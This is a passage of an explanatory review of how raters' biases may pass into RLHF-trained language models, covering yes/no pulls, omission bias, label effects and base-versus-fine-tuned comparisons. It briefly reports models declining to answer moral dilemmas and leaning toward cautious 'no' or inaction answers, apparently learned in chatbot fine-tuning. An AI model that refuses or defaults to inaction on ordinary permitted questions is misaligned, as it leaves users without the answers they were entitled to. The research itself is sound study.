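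People might judge a dog's size differently when they know that it will live in a flat. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues asked a third group the same questions about features but gave them some context, for example that the dogs should not be out of place in small indoor spaces. This group's labels still differed from those of the people who had judged violations. The researchers conclude that judging whether someone has broken a rule is a holistic act that cannot be divided into finding the facts and applying the rule.

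Neither group was obviously biased. Someone who agrees that a dog is large, and knows that large dogs are forbidden, seems committed to calling it a violation. But people may want firmer grounds before they accuse anyone, which is sensible. The practical risk is that a developer collects one kind of label and uses it as if it were the other. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that this is standard practice, because labels about features are cheap and already available.

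The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on both sets of labels. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on feature labels found more violations than human judges did. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as, or more than, problems that developers usually worry about, such as having too little data. The difference in how people label therefore passed into the trained models. But a classifier learns directly from labels, without the reinforcement learning that can enlarge a preference in RLHF.

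Instructions can also affect the examples that people write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 data sets of questions written by paid workers to test language understanding. The instructions usually included a few sample questions, and workers often copied their patterns, which became far too common in the data. Models trained on the data had difficulty with questions that did not follow these patterns. The tasks were not moral ones, but the same could happen when people write example answers for instruction tuning. If the guidelines illustrated a good answer about vaccines with "it would be safer to wait", dozens of contractors might write something similar, whatever their own views. The data would then lean strongly towards inaction because of the one person who wrote the guidelines.

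### What people know or believe about the AI

People may answer differently when they know that an AI will learn from their answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject unfair offers even though doing so costs them money.

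Participants who learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than the others did, and so gave up money to teach it fairness. They did this even when they could not benefit from the AI's training. Many kept doing it in a later session, after the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything.

The participants seem to have acted deliberately and for a moral reason, so it would be odd to call this an error. Observing people for training still changes their behaviour, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know how they normally behave, though the altered choices may be better evidence of how people think an AI should behave. RLHF raters usually know about the training, like some of the participants, but their choices don't cost them money. They may therefore endorse principles in their ratings that they would not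 follow at their own expense.

People's beliefs about who wrote a moral judgement may matter too. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers and written justifications from human volunteers and two early language models in the GPT-3.5 family. The 60 scenarios they used were everyday choices and dilemmas such as the trolley problem. New participants read the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it.

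Participants guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time with one model and 71 per cent with the other. They agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI (effect size d = 0.67 for everyday choices and between 0.3 and 0.5 for moral dilemmas). But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge, they agreed more with answers an AI had actually written, though this preference was clear for only one of the two models.

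Garcia and colleagues call the effect of belief an anti-AI bias, but they recorded participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer rather than assigning them at random. Someone may decide that a machine wrote an answer because they dislike it. The content could also have influenced both whether participants agreed with an answer and whether they thought AI wrote it. Words about weighing lives, such as "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, and the researchers suggest that people expect AI to reason in this way. When the researchers shortened one model's answers and added typing errors, participants found the AI harder to detect, but still agreed less with whatever they took to be its work. Randomly labelling the same texts "human" or "AI" would better test whether belief causes disagreement.

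Even a real aversion to AI might have little effect on RLHF. Raters normally know that AI wrote every answer they see, and a dislike that lowers the ratings of both answers equally does not change the difference between them. But if one answer sounded more like a machine than the other, training would favour a human tone. Training might also disfavour answers that choose by the number of lives saved, if raters associate that reasoning with machines.

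### Confident answers and checking that misleads

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Compared with expert annotators, the crowdworkers underestimated the factual errors in assertive answers. This is a bias in the strict sense, because an assertive tone does not make a statement true. Crowdworkers also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores.

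Moral answers can also sound confident, though raters can't check them against a reference work. A rater who is unsure about the vaccine may prefer a firm rejection of it to a heavily qualified approval. Hosking and colleagues did not test moral questions, so we can only guess that the effect would be as strong there.

People who have time to check an answer do not always judge it better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the subject online. The participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. On average they became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is correct.

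In another experiment, some of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

### Biases inferred from general psychology

Psychologists have documented many more biases than anyone has measured in raters. Shah and colleagues list six that could influence raters' judgements, citing research on people in general, and discuss a preference for length separately. They do not say how most of the six would affect ratings, so the middle column below gives likely effects.

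| Possible bias | Likely effect on ratings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy and recency effects | Extra weight for whatever the rater read first or last | General psychology |
| Egocentric bias | Higher scores for answers that match the rater's own views | General psychology; preference data also show a lean towards answers that agree with the user |
| Self-enhancement bias | Too much trust in one's own first judgement | General psychology |
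| Acquiescence bias | Agreement with whatever the question or answer proposes | General psychology |
| Risk aversion | Higher scores for cautious answers, even at a cost | General psychology |
| Myopia | Too little weight for distant consequences | General psychology |
| Length bias | Higher scores for longer answers | Measured in reward models, only suggested for raters |

Shah and colleagues do not consider the list complete, and they warn that its categories overlap. They also expect new biases to become relevant as AI improves and its answers become harder to judge. For instance, tired or indifferent raters may assume that longer answers are better. In the moral Turing test, length had no detectable effect on agreement, although participants were more likely to think that AI had written the longer answers. But those participants judged short moral justifications one at a time, which is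 quite different from comparing two long answers late in a shift.

It is risky to assume that biases found in general psychology also apply to raters. In the studies of moral judgement, even well-established effects varied widely between cases and study designs, and rating is a paid task with its own instructions. For example, we cannot predict how a contractor will compare two paragraphs about vaccines just from knowing that people are risk-averse when choosing between gambles.

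### The stress hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress shifts raters' preferences, and describe two ways this might happen. Contractors may move between labelling disturbing material and ranking chatbot answers, and carry the strain from one job to the other. The ranking work itself may also expose them to distressing conversations.

Most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little about people who rank answers. The available data sets do not normally record what raters saw earlier, how long they had been working or whether they had taken breaks. The researchers therefore propose an indirect test: searching a model's replies for traces of stressed raters' preferences, such as intense emotional validation at the start. They make five predictions, but testing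 some of them requires data that only companies hold.

Finding such replies would only weakly support the hypothesis, because rested raters might also like warm validation, and a model could learn to give it from its training text. A more direct test would have the same people compare the same answers when rested and again after weeks of distressing work. Until someone runs such a test, the idea is plausible but untested.

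### From biased labels to a trained model

A reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. It can learn to score confident wording highly wherever it appears, because the wording is part of the answer. Its input does not include the answer's position on the rater's screen, so if the software shuffles the positions, a preference for whichever answer comes first will mostly make the labels noisier. If many raters wish to teach an AI fairness, the reward model will learn to favour the answers that this wish leads them to prefer, even though the wish itself is not in the input.

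Studies of raters can show that training data contain a bias, and sometimes how large it is, but the effect on the finished model also depends on what the model had already learned and how strongly developers optimise for the reward. If a request's wording shifts harm scores by 15 points, a model might learn to treat one phrase as more harmful, or the shift might disappear among thousands of requests phrased in other ways. Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately assertive, which is consistent with their findings on crowdworkers.

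A stronger test would be to train models on data that differ only in the bias, much as Balagopalan and colleagues did with their two sets of labels. For omission bias, researchers would first need to measure how strongly raters show it. Nobody in these studies was asked to choose between two equally good answers, one recommending action and the other inaction, so the 60 to 40 split in the vaccine example is still a guess.

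## Tests of trained language models on moral dilemmas

Researchers can also test trained models directly by giving them the vignettes that psychologists give to people and comparing the answers. Human participants usually remember their earlier answers, which can influence their later ones. A model can answer both vignettes in a matched pair thousands of times without this problem, because each request can start a new conversation.

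### Inaction, altruism and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports the best-known tests of this kind, which used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. These were leading models in 2024, and their developers have since replaced all of them.

In the first study, the researchers gave 22 problems to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Dolan (2025) describes the problems in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or expose wrongdoing at work. The other nine were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the group's, such as whether to save water in a drought.

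In the moral dilemmas, the models' answers favored inaction more strongly than people's did, even where acting might have helped more people. Rule-following can't explain all of this preference, because although acting in such a dilemma often breaks a moral rule, the preference appeared whether or not it did. In the collective action problems, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's and more often recommended donating money or helping a competitor. The researchers warn that this altruism may come from fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness and need not reflect deep moral reasoning.

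The second study, with 474 new participants, used reworded dilemmas with the same logical content. The models again preferred inaction. They were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Rewording changed people's answers much less. The third study compared the models with 491 people on everyday problems from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The models showed both biases there too, but people showed neither.

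404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news article based partly on an interview with Cheung, gives figures for both biases. Some questions were about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it did not. In the Reddit scenarios, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

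### Calculating a stance and a pull

A model's answer to a single yes/no question reflects both its view of the case and any bias towards the word "yes" or "no". Asking about the same case with two oppositely worded questions can separate the two. Suppose a researcher asks a model many times whether it approves of the vaccine, and many times whether it opposes the vaccine. The model endorses the vaccine in 30 per cent of its answers to the first question, by saying "yes", and in 90 per cent of its answers to the second, by saying "no".

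The model's stance is the sum of the two rates minus 1, which is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2. The scale runs from −1 (always against the vaccine) to 1 (always for it), so this model is mildly in favour. Its pull is the first rate minus the second, 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and the minus sign means a pull towards "no". A model with the same stance and no pull would endorse the vaccine 60 per cent of the time in both versions. A model that answered "no" to everything would have endorsement rates of 0 and 100 per cent, giving it a stance of 0 and a pull of −1.

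The model in the example would appear to oppose the vaccine if a researcher asked only the first question, and to strongly support it if they asked only the second.

The same calculation applies to action and inaction. In the questions about helping others, the models in Cheung's study chose the altruistic option about 99 per cent of the time when it required no action and about 50 per cent when it did. That gives a stance of about 0.5 towards altruism and a pull of about 0.5 towards inaction. People chose it about half the time in both cases, so both of their numbers are close to 0. If altruism had required action in every question, the models' answers would have looked like people's.

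Without a reversed question, a change in a model's pull towards "yes" or "no" can look like a change in its moral outlook. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley problem and the footbridge case to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, 1,000 times each, and asked for "yes" or "no". The reasoning model answered "yes" more often, and the paper takes this as evidence of a more utilitarian outlook. But "yes" meant sacrificing one person to save five, so a weaker pull towards "no" would also produce more "yes" answers. If reasoning only removed the pull from the model in the vaccine example, its approval in the first question would rise from 30 to 60 per cent while its stance stayed at 0.2. The paper's conclusion may still be right, but the test does not rule out a weaker pull as the explanation.

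### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

A bias towards "no" could come from a preference for the word itself, for the option printed last, or for a negative verdict however it is worded. In a question that ends "yes or no", all three preferences favour the same answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates them by varying the word, its position and the verdict independently.

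Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, mostly in July and August 2026. Huang took the 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, nearly all word for word. Most models ran at more than one level of reasoning (the text a model generates for itself before it answers), so there were 23 configurations, tested over about 1.35 million trials. Two dilemmas about a vet caused many refusals, so the main analysis uses the other 18.

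In the first step, some questions ask whether the model approves of a course of action and others ask whether it opposes it, and each kind ends with "yes or no" in some trials and "no or yes" in others. Huang calculates the pull toward "yes" or "no" separately for each order. Reversing the order doesn't change a preference for a word, but it makes a preference for a position favor the other word. The average of the two pulls therefore measures the preference for a word, and half their difference measures the preference for a position.

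Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull in the study, −0.91, when "yes" came first. This means it answered "no" about 95 per cent of the time across the two directions of the question, where a consistent model would average 50 per cent. The published components imply a pull of about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two pulls, −0.70, reflects a strong pull towards the word "no", and half their difference, −0.21, reflects a weaker pull towards the last option.

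The second step replaces "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. The prompt explains which letter stands for which answer, and Huang tests all eight combinations of verb, letter meaning and printed order so that preferences for a letter or a position balance out. If the model still gives the affirmative answer more than half the time, Huang calls the remaining preference verdict attachment. For Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model preferred the word "no" and the last option in the list, but had no general tendency to reject what the question proposed.

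GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the opposite profile. Its pull in the ordinary yes/no format was −0.08, also indistinguishable from zero, so it would pass a test that only reversed the question. But when letters stood for the answers, its verdict attachment was 0.42, the highest in the study. It gave the affirmative answer about 71 per cent of the time, so it must often have said both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. The attachment also appeared with numbers, symbols and other labels, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42.

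It is unclear why Luna has a strong tendency to affirm when it answers with a label but almost none when it answers "yes" or "no". A tendency to affirm should also increase the number of "yes" answers. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" cancels it out, or perhaps the tendency appears only when the model has to translate its answer into a label.

Luna's result also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang's main test changes a single word, from "approve" to "oppose". In a supplementary test, Huang rewrote the whole question in the style of Cheung and colleagues, so that "yes" endorsed one course in one version and the alternative in the other. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Approving and opposing are not perfect opposites, since a person can do neither, so the higher figure may partly reflect how the model handles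 the word "oppose".

Many of Sonnet 4.5's answers did not follow the required format, and fewer than half of the planned question sets had usable answers to every question. In the letter test, the complete sets covered only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Missing answers are unlikely to have created a pull as large as −0.91, but the pull's exact size is uncertain, and so is the finding that Sonnet 4.5 showed no verdict attachment.

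Every configuration had at least one pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 of the 23 still did after correction for multiple comparisons. Some pulls were towards "yes", such as GPT-5.4-mini's pull of 0.19 when it reasoned briefly. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) had reported a general pull towards "no" in language models, whereas people answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Huang's results suggest that the direction depends on the model and the format.

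### Ratings and free text

Huang also measured each model's stance by asking it to rate how acceptable each course of action was, instead of asking yes/no questions. The scales ran from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, in either direction and with different wordings. The stance is the difference between the ratings of the two courses, again on a scale from −1 to 1. Stances typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of the rating questions, which is not negligible but is far less than the largest pulls in the yes/no format.

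The ratings can also distinguish a response bias from an unusual moral view. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the sacrificial action, with a stance of 0.99, while the average for other leading models was −0.67. Its ratings stayed the same when Huang reversed the scale, and it chose the same action when it answered in its own words, so the format did not produce the answer.

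In the free-text test, a model read the dilemma and the two courses of action, then stated its decision in its own words. Two other models, from different companies, acted as judges and independently classified each answer as favouring one course, favouring the other or making no clear commitment. Huang collected 23,035 answers from 21 of the configurations, and both judges found the same clear decision in 97.5 per cent of them. The judges disagreed on 159 answers, always about whether the answer committed to either course. The free-text decisions and the ratings ranked the dilemmas in much the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

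This is good evidence that models can give a clear decision without a yes/no format and that another model can classify it reliably, but it does not show that the decisions are unbiased. The free-text method removes any preference for a particular word or label. Omission bias is a preference for inaction itself, so it can still affect a free-text answer.

Huang's published ratings give some information about omission bias, though the study was not designed to measure it, because several dilemmas appear in both an action version and an omission version. In one about an endowment, all 23 configurations favoured the course with the better overall consequences more strongly in the omission version. The stance of Claude Opus 5 without reasoning was −0.50 in the action version and 0.43 in the omission version. In a dilemma about medicine, however, the differences went in both directions and averaged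 almost exactly zero. Two dilemmas cannot settle the matter, especially since the versions may also differ in other ways, but they suggest that the strong preference for inaction in 2024 models may not extend to every dilemma in 2026 models.

### Firm views can hide a bias

A bias towards a word changes few of a model's answers when its stance on the case is strong. Huang represents this with the logistic function, the S-shaped curve also used in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the model endorses a course is the logistic function of (stance ± m) / s, where the stance comes from the ratings. The size of the format's effect is m, which is added when the format favours the course and subtracted when it favours rejection. A larger s means that the answers change more gradually from rejection to endorsement as the stance rises.

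Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model's stance is 0, it endorses the course of action 73 per cent of the time in one format and 27 per cent in the other. If its stance is 0.8, the rates are 99 and 95 per cent. The model is equally susceptible either way, but the gap between formats shrinks from 46 points to 4. A test made up of easy cases could therefore fail to show that a model is susceptible.

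This affects how to read small pulls in Huang's results. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little pull, which is fairly good evidence that the yes/no format had little influence on it. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little pull, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option offset each other.

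Reasoning reduced some pulls and hardly changed others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's pull towards zero by 0.70 and Opus 5's by 0.28. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5 had only small pulls of any kind. Luna's ordinary pull hardly changed as reasoning increased, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning created a new pull. Models also do not always reason when asked to. At its low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 answered without any reasoning in 99 per cent of trials.

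### Labels in the Moral Machine

The labels given to the options can affect a model's answer as much as the words "yes" and "no" do. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto later gave similar scenarios to language models and compared their preferences with people's. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated his test with 50,000 scenarios on Llama 2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023.

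Oh and Demberg obtained almost the same results as Takemoto when they used his original labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2". The model appeared to prefer saving more people, to favour men, passengers and people who were breaking the law, and to prefer swerving over driving on. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model now nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. When they swapped the original labels, so that the first scenario became "Case 2" and the second "Case 1", the model strongly preferred the scenario labelled "Case 1".

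A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are not balanced. For example, if "Case 1" is the option that spares women in 60 per cent of scenarios, a model that always chooses "Case 1" will appear to favour women. Oh and Demberg found such imbalances in Takemoto's scenarios. When they balanced the scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several dimensions and chose more or less at random. But in cases without a real dilemma, the models answered accurately under different prompts.

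A small model from 2023 is weak evidence about current ones, but Huang's results show that newer models also have position biases. In the yes/no test, both Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while the larger biases among Claude models were towards the last. With other labels, the same model could lean the other way. Averaging results over both orders is therefore a sensible precaution, though it does not remove every effect of the format.

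### Other patterns in human judgement

Garcia and colleagues found that the two GPT-3.5 models in their moral Turing test were, like people, less likely to choose to sacrifice someone with their own hands than by pulling a lever. This is the clearest case of a copied human pattern, but it comes from old models and well-known dilemmas. A model could reproduce it by learning the usual verdict on each dilemma, without any general reluctance to cause harm in person. It is also unclear whether the pattern is an error.

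*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions from earlier studies of people. The models often avoided causing direct harm, but both models and people also often judged inaction to be immoral. The two findings are compatible, because someone with omission bias may condemn a failure to help and still condemn a harmful act more. They do count against the idea that chatbots always recommend doing nothing. When a model declined to answer, the researchers prompted it to choose one of the options, so some of the recorded judgements were given only after an initial refusal.

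People are often undecided when two options have comparable claims. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), a study of donor organ allocation, found that models rarely showed this indecision. Always giving the same firm answer does not mean that the reasons for it are much stronger, though it may make a model seem more dependable than a person who hesitates. In Huang's tests, wording influenced answers most in close cases.

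### Copied, amplified, absent and new

The table sorts the main findings into the four possible results of training. The last row has no comparison with people, so it can't be sorted.

| Pattern | People | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to cause harm in person | Present | Present in two GPT-3.5 models | Copied |
| Preference for inaction in moral dilemmas | Present | Stronger in four models from 2024 | Amplified |
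| Preference for inaction when helping others | Altruistic about half the time in both versions | About 50 per cent with action, 99 per cent without | New |
| Yes–no bias in everyday dilemmas | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points | New, or strongly amplified |
| Agreement with whatever a survey proposes | Common | A pull towards "no" in Braun's tests | Absent |
| Indecision between patients | Common | Rare | Mostly absent |
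| Pulls towards labels, positions or the affirmative verdict | Not measured in the same tests | Common, in different directions | Unknown |

Yes–no bias could be either new in the models or an amplified human bias. Cheung and colleagues call it new because people did not clearly show it, but if the small human gap of 4.6 points is real, the models amplified it two- to sevenfold. The word "amplified" in their title fits only part of the models' preference for inaction. People presumably had some omission bias for the models to exaggerate in the harder moral dilemmas, but they treated action and inaction alike in the questions about helping others.

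None of these tests measured framing by lives saved or lost, neglect of scale or the identifiable victim effect. The omission of framing is serious, because the framing effect in the disease problem is among the best documented in people.

### Why resemblance does not prove transmission

A chatbot that developers trained to be cautious can look as if it learned omission bias from people. Caution learned from requests about weapons or medicines could carry over to questions about roommates and jobs, where little is at stake.

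The format of a test can also make a model appear to share a human bias. If a question asks "Should you act?", a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to have omission bias, even if it has no preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues addressed this in their second study by asking logically equivalent questions in which "no" did not always mean inaction.

Cheung and colleagues also compared the models with the American public, not with the raters who helped train them, so the apparent amplification could come from the models accurately copying a stronger bias in the raters.

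Models can acquire a bias from human judgements even if people do not show that bias themselves. People rarely say "no" to both versions of a question, but they may prefer cautious refusals when they rate a chatbot's answers, and a model trained on those ratings could develop a habit of saying "no". Comparing finished models with people cannot test this possibility. Testing it requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, which Cheung and colleagues attempted with Llama 3.1 in their fourth study.

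## Experiments that locate the stage of training where a bias arises

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the chatbot that Meta made from it. They also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

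Centaur was fine-tuned on human behaviour but lacks these biases, which suggests that they come from something specific to chatbot training. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, the researchers add that the intuitions of ordinary people and developers can be "a bad guide to moral AI".

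In their abstract, they write only that the biases "likely arise" from this fine-tuning. That hedge is justified, because the comparison covers one family of models and treats everything Meta did between the base model and the chatbot as a single step. It can't show whether the biases arose because raters preferred inaction or because developers deliberately taught caution. Centaur may also have had little chance to learn omission bias, if few of the 160 experiments involved moral choices.

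*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar pattern when testing base models and their fine-tuned versions for three biases that are not moral. The first, the certainty effect, appears when people choose between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and then between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second choice multiplies both chances by four, but many people switch from the larger prize to the sure one. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people tend to accept "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent", although the conclusion does not follow. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior third product changes people's choice between the other two.

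Each score in the table is how often a model chose the target answer in the version meant to trigger the bias, minus how often it did so in a control version. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the direction humans show, and a negative score is a shift in the opposite direction.

| Bias | GPT-3 base | GPT-3.5, instruction tuning | GPT-3.5, with RLHF | T5 base | T5 tuned | Mistral base | Mistral tuned |
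|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

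The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after fine-tuning in all three families, but the decoy effect followed no clear pattern. The GPT columns suggest that most of the belief bias came with instruction tuning and much of the certainty effect with RLHF. However, OpenAI did not build these models as a controlled experiment, and they may differ in other ways.

### The side-effect effect, before and after

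A moral example is the side-effect effect, in which people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested models for it with 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated each story 283 times, scoring from 0 to 10 how intentionally the character had caused the side effect. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

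| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of these stories, and the gap in their ratings was 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues write that models often amplify human biases, but only two of the six fine-tuned models exceeded this figure. The human sample was also small. The gap may not be an error if "intentionally" is partly a moral word.

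The researchers then looked for the effect inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. Harmful and helpful stories produced nearly the same average activations at every layer of the base models, but clearly different averages in the fine-tuned models, mostly in the middle and later layers.

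To test whether these differences matter, the researchers ran a story through the base model, copied its activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish the calculation. They repeated this for every layer. Copying activations at the most effective layer reduced the gap to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

Raimondi and colleagues say that patching one critical layer is enough to eliminate the effect. But the copied activations carry the results of all the base model's layers up to that point, so the patched system is the base model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model after it. It is not very surprising that this system, like the base model, lacks the gap. The result shows that the fine-tuned model's remaining layers do not produce the gap from the base model's activations, but not that a single layer contains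 the bias.

The patched models' average scores on four standard tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. For Mistral, a large gain on one test offset a large loss on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56 to 46 per cent, close to the base model's 43.

### Base models that answer near chance

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. In early trials for the 2023 study, Itzhak and colleagues found that some base models generated more questions instead. They therefore scored base models by which of several preset answers was most probable, but scored fine-tuned models by the text they generated. Some of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' results could come from this change of method.

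A model that answers at random will also appear unbiased, because its answers do not depend on the wording. Suppose a base model has a bias that would shift its answers by 40 percentage points, but it responds to the content of the question only one time in ten and otherwise answers at random. The measured shift will be 4 points. Fine-tuning that only taught the model to respond to the content every time would raise the measured shift to 40 points without strengthening the bias.

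The base models' ratings in the side-effect study could fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful side effects an average of 5.59 and helpful ones 5.35, while random picks from 0 to 10 would average 5 for both. But the same base model scored 63 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68 per cent for the fine-tuned version, so it clearly had abilities that its ratings may not have revealed. A useful check would be to add some stories in which the character plainly intended the result and others in which the character plainly did not. If a base model rated those alike too, we could learn little from its small side-effect gap.

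The same doubt applies to the Llama 3.1 base model in Cheung's study, unless it gave clear and stable answers to the dilemmas. It applies less to Centaur, which was fine-tuned to predict people's answers in experiments. If that skill carried over to the dilemmas, random answering would not explain why Centaur lacked the biases.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared fine-tuned versions of two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The resulting models had different biases, sometimes in opposite directions.

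The researchers first fine-tuned each base model on its usual data set three times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance features of training such as the order of the examples. Some biases changed considerably between seeds. The average scores over three seeds correlated moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A single training run is therefore weak evidence about any one bias.

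The researchers then swapped the data sets, fine-tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. Together with the first step, this swap, which they call cross-tuning, produced 12 models, one for each combination of base model, data set and seed.

Next they tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. For 30 of these they used a public benchmark with 1,000 test cases per bias, each comparing a neutral question with one designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, once directly and once after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. The model received a positive score if mentioning the figure raised its answer.

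Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers measured how far apart the lists were. The average distance between groups was about 12 per cent larger than the distance within them when the models were grouped by base model, and about 4 per cent larger when they were grouped by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for base models, 0.028 for fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Models with the same base model therefore resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data, but even a score of 0.104 means the groups overlapped heavily.

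When the researchers compared scores on individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, grouping the models by fine-tuning data also did significantly better than chance, though worse than grouping them by base model. The paper's conclusion that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases is reasonable if only these two factors are compared, but fine-tuning data evidently had some influence.

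OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design, so models with the same base may resemble each other for reasons other than the text they learned from. A second comparison makes this explanation less likely. It used six publicly available models based on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, which are more alike in size and design, and the base model again predicted the pattern of biases better. But the main experiment changed only the instruction data, so it did not test the effect of swapping raters' preferences and then using RLHF.

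### Reward models that keep the leanings of their base model

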